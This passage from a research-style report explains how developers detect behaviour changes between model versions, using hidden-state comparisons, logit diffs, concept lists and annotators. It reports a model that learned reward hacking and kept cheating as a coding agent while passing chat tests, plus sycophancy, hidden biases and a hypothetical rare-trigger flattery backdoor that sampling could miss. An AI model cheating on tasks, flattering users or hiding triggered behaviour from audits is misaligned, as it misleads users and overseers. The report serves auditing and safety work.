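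They also followed one model through four stages of training. It started out normal, was then trained on synthetic documents about reward hacking (getting credit for a task by cheating), learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and received safety training. At each stage they gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens as it began to answer. These words almost never appeared in the normal model. They appeared after training on the documents alone, became more common after the model learned to cheat, and became less common after safety training but did not disappear.

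By then, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved as a coding agent. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have missed this, while the lens showed signs of it on ordinary requests. But the researchers chose the list of words knowing what the model had learned. For an unfamiliar update, they would have to decide which of thousands of changes in the lens output were worrying.

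### From a changed feature to changed behaviour

Steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but an update may have changed the behaviour in some other way. Kassem and colleagues made the original models give harmful advice by adding a feature, so those models already responded to it before fine-tuning. To show that the update works through the feature, a researcher has to undo the change to that feature in the new version and see whether the old behaviour returns.

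When Kassem and colleagues subtracted the feature from the fine-tuned models, harmful advice became less common, but the effect was weaker than when they added the feature to the original models. The feature therefore seems to account for part of the change. The narrow fine-tuning study restored the old hidden state itself, which addresses the question more directly, but it measured how well the models predicted text, not what they said to users.

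Gurnee and colleagues provide some of the better evidence. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. Its behaviour also improved on uninterrupted tasks, where the lens showed more words like "honest" and "integrity". When the researchers removed those concepts from the hidden states, most of the improvement disappeared. The internal change therefore affected behaviour, though the researchers had designed the training to introduce those concepts.

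### Comparing the outputs instead

The 39% success rate for chat-only investigators makes output testing look weak, but asking a model questions isn't the only way to compare outputs. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both versions on random web text and compare their logits:

change for token y = new logit(y) − old logit(y)

One way to compare two model versions is to record, at each position, the tokens whose logits rose most from the old version to the new one, then count which tokens appear most often. A model fine-tuned on cake baking may give "cake" a slightly higher logit in texts that have nothing to do with food, even if it never writes the word there.

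On models trained on false facts, this method found more relevant tokens than the hidden-state differences did, and helped an investigator more, at every training mixture tested. The mixtures contained up to two ordinary documents for each document on the special topic, well past the point at which the earlier method had failed. On models with many hidden biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of them. In earlier auditing competitions with 52 such biases, some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

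Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, 2026) used an even simpler method, in which a language model describes the differences between two models' outputs. This method performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders and usually found more abstract differences. Greater agreement with users is an abstract difference, so the method seems a natural way to look for something like the GPT-4o problem, though it needs prompts that bring out the sycophancy.

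There is currently little reason to prefer crosscoders for detecting changes in behaviour. Comparing internals is more clearly useful when the two versions' outputs match, as in the copying experiment, or when a developer wants to know what caused a change that other tests have already found.

Comparing hidden states requires access to both versions, which outsiders often lack, so they have to compare the models' answers instead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The researchers were able to notice this because they had a record of the earlier answers. The name alone would not have revealed a change, since a provider can replace a model without renaming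 it.

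## Comparing versions through a fixed set of concepts

A crosscoder has to learn its features again for each pair of models, and someone must then interpret them. Steerling-8B has 33,732 concepts that were named before training. A developer could run its old and new versions on the same prompts, average each concept's activation or contribution, and compare the averages to get a list of changes in plain English, such as more "praise" or less "uncertainty".

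Madsen and colleagues present the shared list as a way to keep explanations in the same form across training runs. To detect changed behaviour with it, a developer has to assume three things:

1. Both versions use the same list of concepts.
2. Each concept's variable means the same thing in both versions.
3. When a concept's contribution changes, the model's behaviour has changed.

A fixed list guarantees only the first.

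### The same list

Steerling-8B meets this condition. Its developers used the same annotator to label the text for pretraining, mid-training and instruction tuning, so "law" has the same label and description throughout. But Madsen and colleagues want future libraries to grow and users to add their own concepts. A concept that exists only in the new version has no earlier value for comparison, and adding it can change the values of existing concepts. If developers added "flattery", for example, some text that used to activate "praise" might activate "flattery" instead, and "praise" would seem to decline.

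Two versions can also use the same list of concepts differently. From mid-training onwards, Steerling-8B counts only the 32 most active known concepts at each token. Suppose "praise" has an activation of 0.10 in two later versions, but ranks 33rd in one and 32nd in the other because an unrelated concept became weaker. Its contribution then jumps from zero to its full value, though its activation hasn't changed. Developers can avoid this by comparing activations before the cut-off is applied.

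### The same meaning

An update can change the transformer, the detector that computes a concept's activation, and the embedding that represents the concept. The concept loss trains the detector to match the same labels each time, but only on the text where the developers apply it. In instruction tuning, they applied it only to the assistant's final answer in each conversation, so nothing directly trained a concept such as "praise" to keep its meaning in the user's messages.

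Shani points out that the field has no shared benchmark for comparing the stability of different concept-based designs. The nearest thing to a real case is Steerling-8B's own training, for which Madsen and colleagues report four averages at three stages:

| Measure | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
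| Known concept alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Independence loss | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

Instruction tuning turned a model that continues text into one that answers requests, which is about as large a change in behaviour as an update can make. Yet the first three measures hardly changed. They were designed to check that the concept module works, and they are poor at detecting change. They also can't show whether individual concepts kept their meaning. If half the concepts gained a point of alignment and the other half lost one, the average would stay the same.

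The independence loss rose by 85% during instruction tuning, although the accompanying text calls the change a decrease. Madsen and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of more overlap between the known and unknown concepts. They suggest that neighbouring passages in a web page usually share concepts, while a user's message and the assistant's answer may not, which makes concepts harder to predict. The concept module's settings don't explain the rise, because the developers kept the same cut-offs and residual dropout as in mid-training.

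Another possibility is that the vectors became longer. The loss squares the covariance between the known and unknown parts without dividing by the size of either. If both parts varied 17% more strongly, with the same correlation between them, the loss would rise by about 87%, because 1.17 to the fourth power is roughly 1.87. Measuring the correlation instead would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the parts of the model that a developer would use to measure change had changed too.

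They had also changed late in pretraining, when the independence loss rose to a peak of about 2.7. A developer comparing checkpoints from before and after that rise would have been measuring them with two rather different instruments.

The small models in the scaling experiments show an even larger shift. In the last fifth of training, the developers lowered the learning rate, stopped substituting true labels and limited the number of active concepts. The independence loss fell from 30–80 to 5–20. Over the same period, the best prediction loss at each compute budget changed by at most 0.11, or about 12% in the probability of the correct token. Continued training may account for some of the fall, but the independence loss can still change this much while a model predicts text about as well as before.

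Overlap matters because it can move a contribution from one part of the explanation to another. Suppose "praise" adds 0.8 to the logit of "great" in the old version. In the new version it adds only 0.4, and an unknown concept that is active at the same moments adds the other 0.4. The contribution from "praise" has halved, even though the model is exactly as likely to write "great" as before.

A developer can check a single concept, such as praise, more directly by running both versions on the same passages, which people have already labelled for that concept. The developer can then see whether the detector still separates passages with praise from those without it, and whether its values are similar in both versions. The developer can also compare the tokens whose logits the concept raises in each version. The few concepts that a comparison flags need this check even when an average over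 thousands of concepts is available.

### More praise, or a more sensitive detector

Suppose a developer worries that an update has made a model more flattering. Each version answers the same 10,000 prompts, and the developer records the average activation of "praise" in each answer. In this invented example, the mean rises from 0.020 to 0.031, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each version. If the answers are independent samples, the test statistic is

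z = (0.031 − 0.020) / √(0.1²/10,000 + 0.1²/10,000) ≈ 7.8

A developer who tests all 33,606 content concepts at the usual 5% level should expect about 1,680 false alarms if nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% by the number of concepts raises the threshold for *z* from 1.96 to about 4.8, and the result for "praise" is still well above it. Because both versions answer the same prompts, a paired test would usually be more sensitive. If the two versions' activations for "praise" had a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, *z* would be about 17.

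The change in activation is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the model may not be giving any more praise than before.

If the update changed only the detector for "praise", adding 0.45 to its raw score before the sigmoid, an activation of 0.020 would rise to 0.031. If the concept adds 4 to the logit of "great" at full strength, its contribution would rise from 0.080 to 0.124, and the residual's contribution would automatically fall by the same 0.044. The output matrix *W* would receive the same vector as before, so every token would keep its old probability and all 10,000 answers could be identical.

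This can't happen in the same way in the stricter design, which has no residual, because a larger activation there changes what reaches *W* unless something else offsets it.

To find out whether the answers contain more praise, the developer can label the text with a separate model that the update didn't touch. Atlas's annotator could do this for Steerling-8B. With invented figures for the share of answers that the annotator labels as praise, three results are possible:

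| Activation of "praise" | Answers labelled as praise | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 to 0.031 | 4.0% to 6.2% | The answers contain more praise |
| 0.020 to 0.031 | 4.0% to 4.1% | The detector or the hidden states changed, but the answers hardly did |
| 0.020 to 0.020 | 4.0% to 6.2% | The variable missed a change in the answers |

With 10,000 answers from each version, the rise from 4.0% to 6.2% gives a *z* of about 7, while the rise to 4.1% could easily be chance. The annotator makes mistakes, but it applies the same rule to both versions. Its labels could still be misleading if, say, the new version wrote much longer answers, because each answer would have more chances to receive the label.

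The annotator doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it would work just as well on an ordinary chatbot. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a related approach, using embeddings with readable features to analyse the text that models write. Labelling the text is a simpler and more direct way to check whether the answers contain more praise than comparing concept activations is.

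If the labels confirm the change, the developer can use the concept model to test its cause by setting "praise" in the new version back to its old level, keeping the residual fixed and generating the answers again. If the extra praise disappears, the change probably came through this variable.

It could also reveal a change that doesn't appear in the output, as when post-training made a Claude model represent the danger of a Tylenol overdose while its reply stayed similar. But the annotator can't confirm such a change. In the second row of the table, the new version might represent praise more strongly without writing it, or its detector might just be more sensitive.

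Running the old detector on the new version's hidden states would help distinguish these cases. If it also gives 0.031, the hidden states have changed, and if it still gives 0.020, only the detector has. This test requires the two versions' hidden states to be similar enough for the old detector to work on both, which is likely after a light update and less certain after extensive retraining.

### A test on harmful medical advice

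Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that explaining two versions of a model separately doesn't explain the difference between them. They fine-tuned four ordinary models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on bad medical advice. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model recommended urgent care in 29% of its answers to 93 prompts about emergencies. After fine-tuning, the rate was significantly lower, by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

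They also trained a placebo version in the same way but on correct medical advice, and its rate did not change significantly. A similar control would help anyone comparing concepts, because it would show which shifts are routine. With 10,000 prompts, a shift of only 0.007 in the mean activation of "praise" would pass the corrected threshold, and almost any further training might move many concepts that far.

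Ciaperoni and colleagues looked for changes inside the model by training one sparse autoencoder on hidden states from both versions and comparing each feature's average activation over 400 medical prompts. Using the same autoencoder for both versions avoids the problem of a detector that changes with the update. However, they had to name the most changed features by hand, from the ten prompts that activated each one most.

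Features for confusion and mood symptoms and for acute injuries became weaker, while one for diet and long-term risk became stronger. Of the 20 features that changed most, eight had become weaker. None of those eight was among the new version's 20 most active features, so someone inspecting only the new version would have missed them.

The features are harder to connect to behaviour. One feature that became stronger was for emergencies involving poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury, yet the new version recommended urgent care less often. A developer who saw only that "emergencies" had risen might have expected the opposite.

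Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore also swapped hidden states between the two versions. When they replaced the new version's hidden state near the end of the network with the old version's, the new version's rate of urgent-care recommendations rose by 11.8 points. The reverse swap lowered the old version's rate by 18.3 points, while swapping hidden states at an early layer had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the later layer carries much of the change. It doesn't show that the named features do, because each swap replaced the whole hidden state.

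Ciaperoni and colleagues also experiment on Steerling-8B, as an example of a model with built-in concepts. But their framework starts from a change in behaviour that someone has already measured, and they present their experiments as illustrations. Guide Labs audited harmful answers from a single version of the model. Using a fixed concept list to discover an unplanned change is still a proposal.

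### Changes that the named concepts miss

Even if every named concept keeps its meaning, an update can work through the unknown concepts or the residual. Because the breakdown is exact in each version, a developer can at least measure how much of a change took that route. For the same token in the same context:

change in logit = change in known part + change in unknown part + change in residual part

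Suppose the logit of "great" at the start of an answer rises by 0.60, of which known concepts supply 0.10, unknown concepts 0.35 and the residual 0.15. A list of changed known concepts would account for only a sixth of the rise. The high concept contribution of 0.893 does not rule this out, because it combines known and unknown concepts and describes the model's predictions as a whole. A small update could lie almost entirely in the remaining 11%.

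Some kinds of behaviour are more likely than others to take this route. For example, a model might start agreeing with users' mistakes more often while still writing about the same topics, and most of the labels describe topics. The few labels for tone and alignment may not capture a change in *when* the model agrees either.

The unknown concepts might capture such a change, but before comparing their values, a developer would have to check that each one still promotes the same tokens after the update.

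The choice of prompts matters just as much. An average rise of 0.011 in "praise" could come from a slight increase in every answer, or entirely from the 5% of prompts in which people ask for feedback on their work, if activation there rose from 0.020 to 0.240. Users would be much more likely to notice the second change. A test set of coding and mathematics questions would miss it, so developers need to compare concepts separately for different kinds of request.

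A large number of prompts can also give false confidence. If the 10,000 prompts were small variations on 100 templates, and all the answers to a template had the same activation, the developer would have only 100 independent samples. *z* would then fall from 7.8 to about 0.8, which is no evidence of a change.

Rare triggers are the hardest case. Suppose an update teaches a model to flatter users whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, which raises "praise" from 0.02 to 1. The phrase would have to appear in about 80 of the 10,000 prompts before the average passed the corrected threshold. Looking for individual answers with extreme activations would work better, because even a handful might be noticeable. But if only one prompt in 100,000 contains the phrase, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case comparing the two versions' concepts on that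 sample would not reveal the trigger.
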